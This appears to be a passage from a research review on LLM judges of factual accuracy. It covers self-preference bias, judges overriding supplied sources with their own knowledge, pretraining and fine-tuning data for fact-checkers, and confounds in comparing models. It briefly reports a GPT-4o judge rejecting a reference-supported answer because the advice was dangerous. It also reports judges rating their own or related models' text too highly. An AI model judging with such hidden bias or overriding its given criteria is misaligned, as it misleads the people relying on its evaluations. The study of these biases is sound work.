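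In one such disagreement, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The supplied text supported this answer but recommended harmful treatments, such as polishing a decayed tooth with sandpaper. When an answer repeated the text, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Knowledge about dentistry probably influenced this verdict, but training that discourages models from approving harmful advice might have influenced it too.

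Sun and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5.2 may make the problem worse, but they did not test it as a judge. They cite a test in which it was told to answer from memory and ignore any passage that contradicted it. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its knowledge to 33.7% with a plausible passage that did not. This is the opposite failure, because the model followed the text when it should have used its memory.

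In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, but it scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. This was the largest such gap among the six models tested. It suggests that a strong model can still have trouble setting its knowledge aside, although GPT-5 set its knowledge aside well as a judge with false references. The tasks differ too much for the two results to show whether GPT-5.2 is a worse judge than GPT-5.

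Models were more likely to follow a passage that contradicted their knowledge when the prompt repeated the passage. Repetition worked at least as well as adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted what they knew. Nobody appears to have tested whether repeating the source or reference also helps a judge.

### Do judges favour text from their own family?

A judge may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer if both are the same model or come from the same developer. For example, a model that learned the wrong date for a treaty may write that date in an answer and then mark it correct when judging the answer. A model may also prefer its own style. Either shared mistakes or this preference could produce self-preference, a tendency to rate one's own text too highly.

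High ratings alone do not prove self-preference, because a model's own answers may really be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared judges' ratings with human ratings of the same text. Nine models each answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers for six qualities. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

Judge's rating = baseline + β × human rating + γ × own text + λ × family text

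"Own text" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family text" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. A positive γ means the judge rates its own answers higher than answers that people consider equally good, and λ measures the same preference for answers from related models.

Across all six qualities, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, and judges from both families favoured text by other models in the same family. The bias was small, roughly 0.02 on a scale where most average ratings lay between 0.9 and 1, but it was about as large as the difference in rating between those two models, so it could reverse their ranking.

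An answer is faithful if it reflects its input without unrelated additions. Models differed in how they rated the faithfulness of their own text. Mistral Large favoured its own text more on this quality than on others, while Llama 3 8B rated its own text much too low. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference when rating "logical correctness", which includes factual accuracy. Self-preference may therefore be a bigger problem when judging facts about the world than when checking text against a source.

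These estimates depend on the human ratings. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators averaged only 0.28, partly because nearly all the answers got high ratings. If the human ratings miss real differences in quality, those differences can appear as bias in the estimates. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other model families, which makes it less likely that missed differences in quality explain the measured bias.

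*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a 2026 comparison of medical judges, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so most of it must come from the text itself.

A model usually assigns a high probability to the words in its own writing, and this familiarity may be one reason it favors that writing as a judge. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some self-preference remained when judges compared their own text with other text that was about as familiar to them. The remaining preference was clear on programming tasks but very slight on health questions.

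Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models choose sets of story requirements from a shared list and then judge one another's choices. When the judges weren't told which model had made each choice, they no longer favoured their own. When choices were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own, even if another model had made them. Hiding names from the judge is still worthwhile, but it is safer to also use a judge from a different model family than the writer.

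None of these experiments shows whether shared pretraining causes the preference, because models in a family often share post-training data and methods too. No study has tested whether judges favor these answers because the wording is familiar or because they share the same false beliefs.

### What is known about the pretraining corpus?

No published experiment appears to have pretrained otherwise identical LLMs on different corpora and then compared their factuality verdicts. Luo and colleagues compared Llama with Llama 2, but those models differ in the amount of pretraining text, its sources and the input limit.

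Such an experiment is possible on a small scale. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes OLMo-2 models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters trained on different amounts of text from one corpus. The researchers studied how pretraining and retrieval work together but did not test the models as judges.

Researchers have also tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. Kim and colleagues found that Pythia at first followed a text that contradicted its knowledge, but increasingly gave answers from memory as pretraining continued. By the end, this tendency was strongest in the largest Pythia models. More pretraining may therefore give a judge more useful knowledge while making it less likely to follow a source, at least until instruction tuning reverses the tendency.

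To find out which features of a corpus cause this, the same researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people:

- When each document stated a fact only once, models learned to recall facts but not to read them from a text.
- When documents repeated facts in different words, models learned both skills but always preferred the text in a conflict.
- When 1% of the first mentions were wrong, models came to prefer memory. By the end of training, they could read facts about unfamiliar people only 31.5% of the time.
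- When some people also appeared far more often than others, that figure rose to 84.0%. The models then relied on memory for people they had seen often and on the text for those they had seen rarely.

Cleaning a corpus too thoroughly could therefore affect how a model weighs a source against its own knowledge. But these models had only eight layers and answered questions about four kinds of fact, so the results may not apply to a large judge model.

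*FactKB* (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of how corpus content affects actual judges. It made three versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, by continuing its pretraining on facts from YAGO, a database of people, places and other things. One version learned to fill in missing facts about a single subject, another did so with a Wikipedia paragraph as evidence, and the third completed chains of facts, such as that the University of Edinburgh is in Scotland, which is in Europe. The extra text was only 2.7 to 12.2 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned each version on the same labelled news summaries and compared it with a RoBERTa model that had skipped the extra pretraining. The table gives balanced accuracy.

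| Test set | RoBERTa | Three FactKB versions |
|---|---|---|
| FactCollect (news summaries) | 76.1 | 89.1 to 89.4 |
| CovidFact (claims about COVID-19) | 59.0 | 63.7 to 64.8 |
| HealthVer (health claims) | 55.0 | 58.5 to 60.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 58.1 | 61.4 to 63.1 |

All three versions improved on every test set. The 13-point gain on news may be less reliable than the others, because the researchers report how much scores varied between training runs for FactKB but not for RoBERTa on that test. The gains of 3 to 6 points on science and health are more reliable, though all the scores there remained low.

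The improvement may have little to do with learning particular facts. Feng and colleagues built the chains of facts from six databases, and RoBERTa scored between 86.6% and 89.1% on news with each one. UMLS, a database of medical terms, gave 88.4%, almost as much as YAGO. Medical facts are unlikely to help much with news summaries, so the model may have benefited from practice in connecting names and relationships. Too large a corpus or too many passes through it could lower accuracy.

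There is only indirect evidence on how the date of the pretraining data affects a judge's verdicts. A judge with old training data might reject an answer that became true only recently. Yet an August 2024 version of GPT-4o accepted about 97% of the correct answers on FreshQA when the references were from August 2025, so it can evidently follow a newer reference in most cases. However, many of those answers had not changed between those dates. A fairer test would use only facts that changed after the judge's training data ended.

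Overlap between the pretraining corpus and test sets is even harder to study. A judge trained on a benchmark's labels could repeat them without checking the texts, which would raise its score. A judge trained on the articles but not the labels might use details missing from the excerpt in the prompt and accept a claim that the excerpt does not support, which would lower its score.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that most of their judges showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. They suggest that, because the summarisation datasets were older, developers might have used them to train models to prefer text by people or by other models. They could not test this because they did not have the training data. Researchers could check it using judges built from models whose training data is public, and tests with invented people and events would largely avoid the problem.

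## Which fine-tuning data make a better evaluator?

Most developers can't change a model's pretraining, but they can choose the examples for fine-tuning. For a source-grounded judge, each example consists of a document, a claim and a label. Supported claims are easy to collect, but unsupported ones are harder because their errors should resemble those of real systems and their labels should be correct. People can write or label only a limited number of examples, so developers often use large models to produce training examples for smaller models.

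| Source of examples | Where the unsupported claims come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human entailment pairs, such as ANLI | People write them | The texts are short, unlike a document and its summary |
| Edited summaries, such as DocNLI | A program or model changes parts of a human-written summary | Some edits introduce no error, and real systems make other errors |
| Model-labelled summaries | Summarisation models make real errors, and a larger model finds them | The larger model gets some labels wrong |
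| Constructed examples | A large model writes a claim or document so that a chosen fact is wrong or missing | The text may contain traces of how the model wrote it |

Annotators wrote ANLI's claims to try to fool a model. Its labels are entailment, neutral and contradiction, and developers of yes-or-no judges merge the last two into "unsupported".

### How to build one unsupported example

One procedure in *MiniCheck* starts from a real claim and changes the document instead of the claim. A sentence from Wikipedia says that more than 5,000 members of a caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The procedure turns it into training examples in five steps:

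1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, one about the people staying there and one about the capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and the other says that renovations doubled its capacity.
3. GPT-4 writes a short article that includes all four sentences in its own words. This article and the claim form a supported example.
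4. GPT-4 writes another article but leaves out one sentence, such as the one with the old capacity. A reader now learns that the capacity doubled, but not that it reached 3,000.
5. GPT-4 checks whether the other sentence in the pair and the remaining facts still support the capacity. If they don't, the new article and the claim form an unsupported example.

The check in step 5 matters because 53% of the articles with a missing sentence still supported the claim. The developers discarded those articles, then paired each remaining one with the whole claim and with parts of it.

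| Article | Whole claim | "Over 5,000 were staying there" | "The capacity is 3,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the old capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the caravan | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Each claim appears with both labels, so a model can't learn to recognise unsupported claims from their wording alone. It has to compare every part of the claim with the article.

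A companion procedure starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a third of an article in one sentence. The developers then remove sentences from that passage one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. Each procedure produced about 7,000 examples.

Many of the labels are wrong. Three of the developers checked 40 examples from each procedure and, after agreeing on the right answers, found that 80% and 78% of the labels were correct. Before discussion, their individual verdicts were correct 85% and 88% of the time.

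### What the constructed examples add

The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model was fine-tuned on these 14,000 examples and 21,000 from ANLI. Its developers retrained it without some of the data and tested each version on the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact.

| Training data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| ANLI and both constructed sets | 74.7 |
| Without the examples that start from claims | 72.7 |
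| Without the examples that start from news articles | 71.5 |
| ANLI only | 59.9 |

Either constructed set alone provides most of the 14.8-point gain. These scores all use a fixed decision threshold. When the developers tuned the threshold for each dataset, the full model scored 75.1 and the ANLI version 69.1, a gap of 6 points. More than half of the original gain therefore came from outputs that better suited the fixed threshold, and the rest from better distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. Both improvements help anyone who has no labelled examples for tuning the threshold.

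How carefully the training examples are made also seems to matter. The developers tried two shortcuts, having GPT-4 write supporting and unsupporting documents directly or insert errors into summaries. Models trained on 7,000 of these examples did poorly on held-out examples from the longer procedures, and one scored below chance. That test favours data from the longer procedures, but a model trained only on the claim-based examples also beat every earlier checker they tested on the news-based ones, and a model trained only on the news-based examples did the same on the claim-based ones.

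With this training, the small model almost matched GPT-4, which scored 75.3 with a zero-shot prompt. The small model checked all 13,000 test claims for $0.24 in rented computing time, while GPT-4 cost $107. Their average scores were similar, but they differed widely on some datasets. GPT-4 led by 8 points on WiCE, which contains Wikipedia claims and the pages they cite, while MiniCheck led by 7 on ClaimVerify, which contains search engines' answers.

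T5-NLI-Mixed scored 61.0, much worse than MiniCheck, even though it has 11 billion parameters, about 14 times as many. It was trained on 1.7 million entailment examples, which were less suitable than MiniCheck's data.

### Real errors or edited summaries?

A developer can also collect errors that summarisation models actually make, instead of planting them. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) trained five sizes of the T5 model to summarise news and had all five summarise the same articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each of the resulting 1.4 million summaries as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Using several sizes produced summaries of widely varying quality. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's.

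The researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these summaries and ANLI. Its average AUROC on five sets of news summaries was 87.8 (on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 82.7 for T5 trained on ANLI alone and 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM. The researchers suggest that T5 outperformed its teacher, FLAN-PaLM, because it specialised in one task and had trained on text like that in the tests. The tests use CNN/DailyMail, the source of TrueTeacher's articles, and XSum, on which its summarisation models were trained.

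Experts checked 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labeled inconsistent and 50 that it had labeled consistent. It was right about 49 of the first group and 40 of the second, so almost all of its mistakes were inconsistent summaries that it had labeled consistent. About two-thirds of the full dataset is labeled consistent, so at these rates roughly 86% of all the labels would be correct. An extra filtering step made the labels more accurate but did not improve the student.

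Gekhman and colleagues also compared their method with four that edit existing text. FactCC uses fixed rules to change sentences from the article, DocNLI replaces words and names in human summaries, and FactEdit and Falsesum use a model to fill in parts of human summaries. Each method supplied 100,000 examples based on CNN/DailyMail articles, which the researchers added to ANLI to train an 11-billion-parameter T5. The table gives average AUROC.

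| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| With FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| With DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| With FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| With Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| With TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum did as well as TrueTeacher on articles from CNN/DailyMail, the familiar collection, but lowered accuracy on XSum by almost 10 points. A developer who tested only on CNN/DailyMail would have missed this drop. TrueTeacher was the only method that did not lower accuracy on XSum, but it raised it by just 1 point. It also had an advantage there, because summarisers trained on XSum had written its summaries. The judge was therefore probably familiar with the style of the XSum test summaries, though not with the articles.

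Edited summaries can fail because the edit does not create an error. One human summary said that a sinkhole had nearly swallowed a Los Angeles fire engine. Falsesum replaced "sinkhole" with "water" and labelled the result inconsistent, although the article describes a water-logged sinkhole. To separate the effect of such labels from the effect of unrealistic text, the researchers changed one at a time:

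| Summaries | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum's edits | Falsesum's | 80.8 |
| Falsesum's edits | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 |
| Real model summaries | FLAN-PaLM's, with some flipped at random | 85.5 |
| Real model summaries | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 |

Better labels and more realistic summaries each brought at least four-fifths of the total gain on their own. The experiment may overstate the benefit of realistic summaries, because the researchers flipped labels at random to match Falsesum's estimated accuracy. Falsesum's mistakes follow patterns, such as treating any replaced noun as an error, and a model can learn patterns more easily than random noise.

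Better data also made up for a large difference in model size. T5-base scored 81.9 on the five test sets when trained on ANLI and TrueTeacher's examples, while the much larger 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 82.0 when trained on ANLI alone.

### Can less data be better?

Unlike MiniCheck, AlignScore, a checker from 2023, used as many training examples as possible. It is a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million pairs of a text and a claim, which were converted from datasets for seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. It splits a long document into passages of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the claim against every passage, and averages the sentences' best scores.

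In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found many faulty examples in AlignScore's training data. Most question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so AlignScore's developers had used a model to invent wrong ones. Some of the invented answers were identical or nearly identical to the correct one but were still labelled as wrong. Wang and colleagues removed these, dropped four datasets that did not help and left out documents too long for the evaluator to read in full. They kept up to 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, 452,000 in total.

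The final checker, LIM-RA, also uses a different base model, a version of DeBERTa that other researchers had already trained on entailment data. The average AUROC over three benchmarks shows how much each change contributed.

| Base model | Further training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | AlignScore's 4.7 million examples | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa | 452,000 cleaned examples | 83.6 |
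| DeBERTa with entailment training | None | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa with entailment training | 452,000 cleaned examples | 86.0 |
| DeBERTa with entailment training | The same, plus altered names and numbers | 86.4 |

With RoBERTa, the smaller, cleaner set improved the score by 0.9 points. Most of LIM-RA's total 3.2-point lead depended on combining the cleaned data with a base model already trained on entailment. Still, the result shows that about nine-tenths of AlignScore's examples were unnecessary.

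When Wang and colleagues varied the number of cleaned examples, DeBERTa did best with 452,000 and RoBERTa with 1.6 million, so the result does not show that 10% is the right amount in general. They also appear to have chosen the amount using the same benchmarks on which they report the final scores, which would make it look slightly better than it is.

MiniCheck improved AlignScore with little data in another way, by training it further on 14,000 constructed examples. This raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4 to 72.7.

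### Claims that combine several documents

Small verifiers do worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues tried to fix this with multi-hop examples, in which a claim combines facts from several documents. Llama 3.1 405B extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it and answers the question from another article. For example, it takes from the article on computers the fact that they can execute programs, writes a question about what a program is and answers it from the article on computer programs. After several rounds, it writes a claim that combines the facts. To make an unsupported example, the researchers remove some of the source articles or change a detail in the claim.

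ClearCheck is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 57,000 ANLI examples and 25,200 multi-hop examples. ClearCheck's macro F1 was 83.8 on CLEARFACTS, a corrected benchmark from the same paper, compared with 81.1 for a version fine-tuned on the ANLI examples alone. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2 with a zero-shot prompt and 73.9 with nine solved examples in the prompt.

Most of the improvement came from the two hardest parts of the benchmark. Scores rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench (tables and other complex material) and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover (multi-document claims), but only from 80.8 to 81.1 on the LLM-AggreFact claims. These dataset scores are too low for their average to match the overall scores. The appendix gives higher dataset scores that are consistent with the overall scores, but it omits the version trained only on ANLI.

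The multi-hop examples helped only when the training data included written reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B had supplied both a short answer and a chain of thought for every training example, and the smaller model learned to produce either. When the researchers removed the reasoning from training, the score fell to 80.9, slightly below the version trained on ANLI with reasoning. Training on the reasoning improved ClearCheck's verdicts even when it gave them without writing out its reasoning. Adding the multi-hop set also increased the number of training examples by 44%, and the researchers did not test whether the same number of extra ANLI examples would have helped as much.

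The table compares two small verifiers with o1, prompted with nine solved examples. It uses the appendix scores where they are complete.

| Test set | MiniCheck 7B | ClearCheck 8B | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 89.8 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| LLM-AggreFact claims | 86.7 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| Hover | 76.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench | 60.0 | 67.9 | 78.5 |
| Overall | 81.2 | 83.8 | 88.7 |

MiniCheck 7B is within about 4 points of o1 on scientific claims and the LLM-AggreFact claims, but 11 points behind on Hover and 18 behind on CoverBench. On CoverBench, it scores below the untuned Llama 3.1 8B given nine solved examples (63.7). MiniCheck's training examples are short prose articles, which probably provide little training on tables. ClearCheck closes about two-thirds of the gap between MiniCheck and o1 on Hover, and less than half of it on CoverBench.

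ClearCheck's overall lead over MiniCheck 7B is less certain than its improvement over the ANLI version. With the original labels, ClearCheck scored 73.6 and MiniCheck 7B scored 73.4. The lead grew to 2.6 points only after the correction, and ClearCheck's teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, was one of the four models used to choose which labels people would recheck. The multi-hop examples helped with both sets of labels: the gain for direct answers was 2 points before the correction and 2.7 after.

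### Examples with a named type of error

A verifier can also learn to say what is wrong with a claim. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used large models to write supported claims about news and encyclopedia articles, then make copies with one error each, using nine methods. One method turns a forecast into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another makes a term too broad, such as by shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Others swap names, reverse cause and effect, merge two people's actions or add outside information.

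The model that inserts the error can also supply the evidence, the type of error, an explanation and the correct sentence, because it made the change. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 15,660 examples to produce all of these.

On 519 new examples with planted errors, the fine-tuned Llama identified the right category 90.9% of the time, averaged over seven categories (six types of error and "no error"). The best prompted model, GPT-4o with one example, scored 64.7%. The Qwen version's reported score is 92.3%, but its percentages do not fit the number of test examples in each category, so the Llama result is more reliable.

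The tuned models had learned exactly these categories from the same procedure, while the prompted models had only instructions and at most one example. GPT-5 recognised only 41% of the error-free claims as error-free. Yet it had the highest average macro F1 on six existing datasets with yes-or-no labels:

| Judge | Macro F1 on six datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned on InFi-Check | 83.7 |
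| MiniCheck | 81.4 |
| ClearCheck | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on InFi-Check | 77.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 62.4 |

GPT-5's poor result on the planted errors therefore probably reflects the benchmark's format and categories more than an inability to find errors. The base model also matters, since the Llama version scored 6 points lower than the Qwen version after training on the same data. ClearCheck, which also starts from Llama 3.1 8B, scored 2 points higher than InFi-Check's Llama version, so training on error types did not beat training on multi-hop reasoning on these tests.

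The additional outputs did help within InFi-Check. When Bai and colleagues trained Llama to give only the category, its accuracy on the planted errors was 20.6%. Training it to also cite evidence and analyse each sentence separately raised accuracy to 75.0%, and adding explanations and corrections raised it to 90.9%. Bai and colleagues also trained the Qwen version on the same texts with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error", and report that it did much worse on the six outside datasets.

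Longer answers reduce the savings from using a small model. Running the tuned Llama on the 519 examples cost $3.90, about a sixth of the $23.90 for GPT-5, whereas MiniCheck cost less than a four-hundredth as much as GPT-4.

### Does a small tuned model beat a large prompted one?

*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with GPT-5.4. Every passage in the data contains an inconsistency, so the models only have to name its type from a list of 11, not decide whether there is one. In one passage, a company requires safety certification for all frontline staff, but later makes it voluntary for those who are not supervisors. The correct type is "normative and policy".

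EmbeddingGemma, a model with 300 million parameters, turns a text into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier predicts the type. In the table, "before tuning" means that the researchers trained only this classifier or, for the Qwen models and GPT-5.4, gave the model a prompt with definitions and one example of each type. The tuned models were trained on 4,158 passages, and the test used another 1,782.

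| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 300M | 27.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | – |

All three tuned models in the table scored within 2 points of GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tuning also cut the larger Qwen model's lead over the smaller one from almost 16 points to just over 1. EmbeddingGemma took four minutes to train, compared with two and a half hours for the larger Qwen model.

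These results may reflect learning a set of categories more than understanding financial text. Language models wrote the passages, planted the inconsistencies and checked them, and no person reviewed the labels. Some types of inconsistency overlap, and the tuned EmbeddingGemma classified 20% of the "factual" conflicts as "temporal" even with help in locating the conflict. A model can learn this dataset's boundaries between types from thousands of examples, but not from one example of each. FinBERT, which was already trained on financial text, did no better than EmbeddingGemma.

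Showing the classifier the two conflicting statements also helped, though much less than citing evidence did in InFi-Check. Accuracy rose from 61.9% to 65.3% with the correct pair, and to 63.3% when another model had to find the pair. Accuracy fell to about 50% with irrelevant statements.

The next table collects comparisons of small tuned models with larger prompted ones. The metrics differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

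| Tuned model | Prompted model | Test | Tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 11B with TrueTeacher | FLAN-PaLM 540B | News summaries | 87.8 | 84.9 |
| MiniCheck 770M | GPT-4 | Ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | GPT-4o, zero-shot | CLEARFACTS | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | GPT-4o, nine examples | CLEARFACTS | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| InFi-Check, Llama 8B | GPT-4o, one example | Planted errors of known types | 90.9 | 64.7 |
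| InFi-Check, Qwen 8B | GPT-5 | Six outside datasets | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| EmbeddingGemma 300M | GPT-5.4 | Types of financial inconsistency | 61.9 | 61.3 |

Fine-tuned models win most clearly on tests that resemble their training data. On broader collections, the small fine-tuned models come close to the large models, and the result can depend on the prompt. ClearCheck scores slightly higher than GPT-4o when the prompt has no solved examples, but 3.5 points lower when it does. Testing the large model only with a zero-shot prompt can therefore make fine-tuning look better than it is. None of these comparisons includes a model as recent as gpt-6-sol.

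All the tuned models learned by imitating supplied labels or answers. Reinforcement learning could instead reward a verifier for reaching the right verdict, whatever reasoning it used. These experiments do not test whether that would work better.

### Which gains survive on unfamiliar material?

Training on one type of error mainly improves detection of that type. AlignScore accepted a claim with "Marie Louise" misspelled as "Mari Louze", and it rejected one with "2,000 ft" written as "2000 ft". Wang and colleagues therefore added about 40,000 examples with altered names and numbers. AUROC rose from 64.0 to 84.8 on new examples of altered names and from 88.0 to 91.8 on new examples of altered numbers. Average AUROC on the three general benchmarks rose by only 0.4.

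Planted errors can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. To test this, Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 plant the errors in a new test set. The tuned Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.7%, but the new set may have been harder, since the best prompted model, o3, also fell, from 60.8% to 45.3%. The tuned Llama was still far ahead of o3, so it had learned more than how one particular model writes errors. Both sets used the same types of error and were built the same way, so the result does not show how well the tuned model would find an unfamiliar type.

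The evidence is more encouraging for unfamiliar subjects. On SummEdits, a benchmark of edited summaries from ten domains, LIM-RA beat AlignScore by 15 points on Shakespeare and 10 on legislation, although the two also had different base models. ClearCheck's gain on CoverBench is stronger evidence because the base model stayed the same. ClearCheck's multi-hop training examples came from Wikipedia, while CoverBench includes financial tables and structured data.

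Gains can also vary widely with the kind of text being judged. Tuning on InFi-Check's news and encyclopedia articles raised Qwen3 8B's macro F1 by 23.5 points on search engines' answers and 20.1 on answers to experts' questions. The gain was only 2.7 points on summaries of media interviews and 4.3 on summaries of council meetings.

TrueTeacher's examples helped even in languages they did not include, and they helped more when they covered several languages instead of one. Gekhman and colleagues added 100,000 English examples to a multilingual model's entailment training, and its AUROC improved in 32 of 45 languages. When they divided the same number of examples among English, French, Spanish and German, it improved in 35. Average AUROC over all test examples rose from 71.6 without the added data to 73.8 with English alone and 75.3 with the four languages.

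## Why is it hard to separate the four effects?

Two judges rarely differ in only one way. The larger of two models may come from a later release, and a fine-tuned model may have been trained on a larger model's answers. The table shows the macro F1 scores that Seo and colleagues published for Llama models on CLEARFACTS, their corrected benchmark. These scores illustrate how a simple comparison can mix several effects.

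| Change | Before and after | Difference | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 70 billion parameters, without examples | 67.2 to 78.1 | +10.9 | The larger model is Llama 3.3, a later release than Llama 3.1 |
| Nine solved examples in the 8B model's prompt | 67.2 to 73.9 | +6.7 | The instruction became stricter |
| Nine solved examples in the 70B model's prompt | 78.1 to 84.8 | +6.7 | The instruction became stricter |
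| Fine-tuning the 8B model on ANLI | 67.2 to 81.1 | +13.9 | The model learned from answers by Llama 3.1 405B |
| Adding multi-hop examples to ANLI | 81.1 to 83.8 | +2.7 | The training set grew by 44% |

The ranking of the factors depends on the starting point, although the differences seem to put fine-tuning data first, size second and the prompt third. Fine-tuning on ANLI gains 13.9 points over the untuned model without examples, but only 7.2 over the same model with them. Fine-tuning and solved examples both show a model what counts as support, so their gains probably overlap. If the two gains added up in full, a tuned model that also receives examples would score 87.8, which is higher than the 86.5 that its teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, reached with examples.

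The teacher also makes it hard to separate the effect of fine-tuning data from that of size, because it is fifty times larger than the fine-tuned model. Training another copy on the same ANLI pairs with only their human labels would show how much the teacher contributed.

The size comparison has a similar problem, because Meta may have changed the training between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. Comparing the 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3.1 405B, which comes from the same release, avoids this confound (a second difference that could explain the result). With nine examples, the larger model scored 12.6 points higher. However, this comparison adds two other confounds, because Seo and colleagues ran the larger model in a compressed form with eight bits per parameter, and its output had helped determine which labels people would recheck.

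Sometimes the effects are hard to separate because nobody ran the necessary experiment. The fine-tuned model scored 83.8 with multi-hop examples and written reasoning in its training data, 81.1 without the multi-hop examples, and 80.9 without the reasoning. These scores don't show whether multi-hop examples help only when combined with reasoning, because nobody trained a version with neither. If that version scored 78.2, the multi-hop examples would add 2.7 points with or without reasoning, but if it scored 80.9, they would add nothing without reasoning.

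One comparison separates the effect of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data and method. ClearCheck, the model tuned on both datasets, beat the specialised verifier MiniCheck 7B by 2.6 points, but the two start from different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM2.5 7B. Seo and colleagues therefore also trained InternLM on ClearCheck's data, and it scored 82.8 without written reasoning. Changing MiniCheck's training data and method thus added 1.6 points, and then switching the base model to Llama added 1.0. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the difference between the base models was 1.9 points. With the original labels, ClearCheck and MiniCheck scored almost the same.

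### Other common confounds

Larger models in a family may also be pretrained on more text. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on about 250 times as much text as the smallest. A developer may also train a family's small models to imitate a large one. This can narrow the gap in accuracy between sizes, in which case comparing them would understate the effect of adding parameters while keeping the text the same.

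Outsiders do not know the size or training data of many closed models. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers do not report how much test material appeared in their training data, and that outsiders cannot measure this without access to the data. Even when the training data is known, its effect can be hard to predict. Familiarity with a test's material usually raises scores, but training on news summaries probably lowered the scores of T0 and FLAN-T5 on Tam and colleagues' news benchmark.

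If researchers revise a prompt until one model does well and then test five others with it, the comparison favours the first model. In the CLEARFACTS experiment, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o drafted the reasoning in the nine solved examples. Models trained similarly to those two may follow that reasoning more easily, which could be one reason why the examples did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Differences in technical settings can also look like differences between models. *JudgeSense* gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 output tokens, because a tighter limit for some judges could have cut off their answers. It could not use the same temperature setting for every judge, because Claude Opus 4.7 did not accept an explicit temperature and ran at its default, while the other 24 judges ran at zero.

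### Why "the effect of size" may have no single value

Even without confounds, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Statisticians call this an interaction. Two sizes and two prompts give four scores:

| | No examples | Nine examples | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 | +6.7 |
| Gain from the larger model | +10.9 | +10.9 | 0.0 |

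The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction:

Interaction = (large with examples − large without) − (small with examples − small without)

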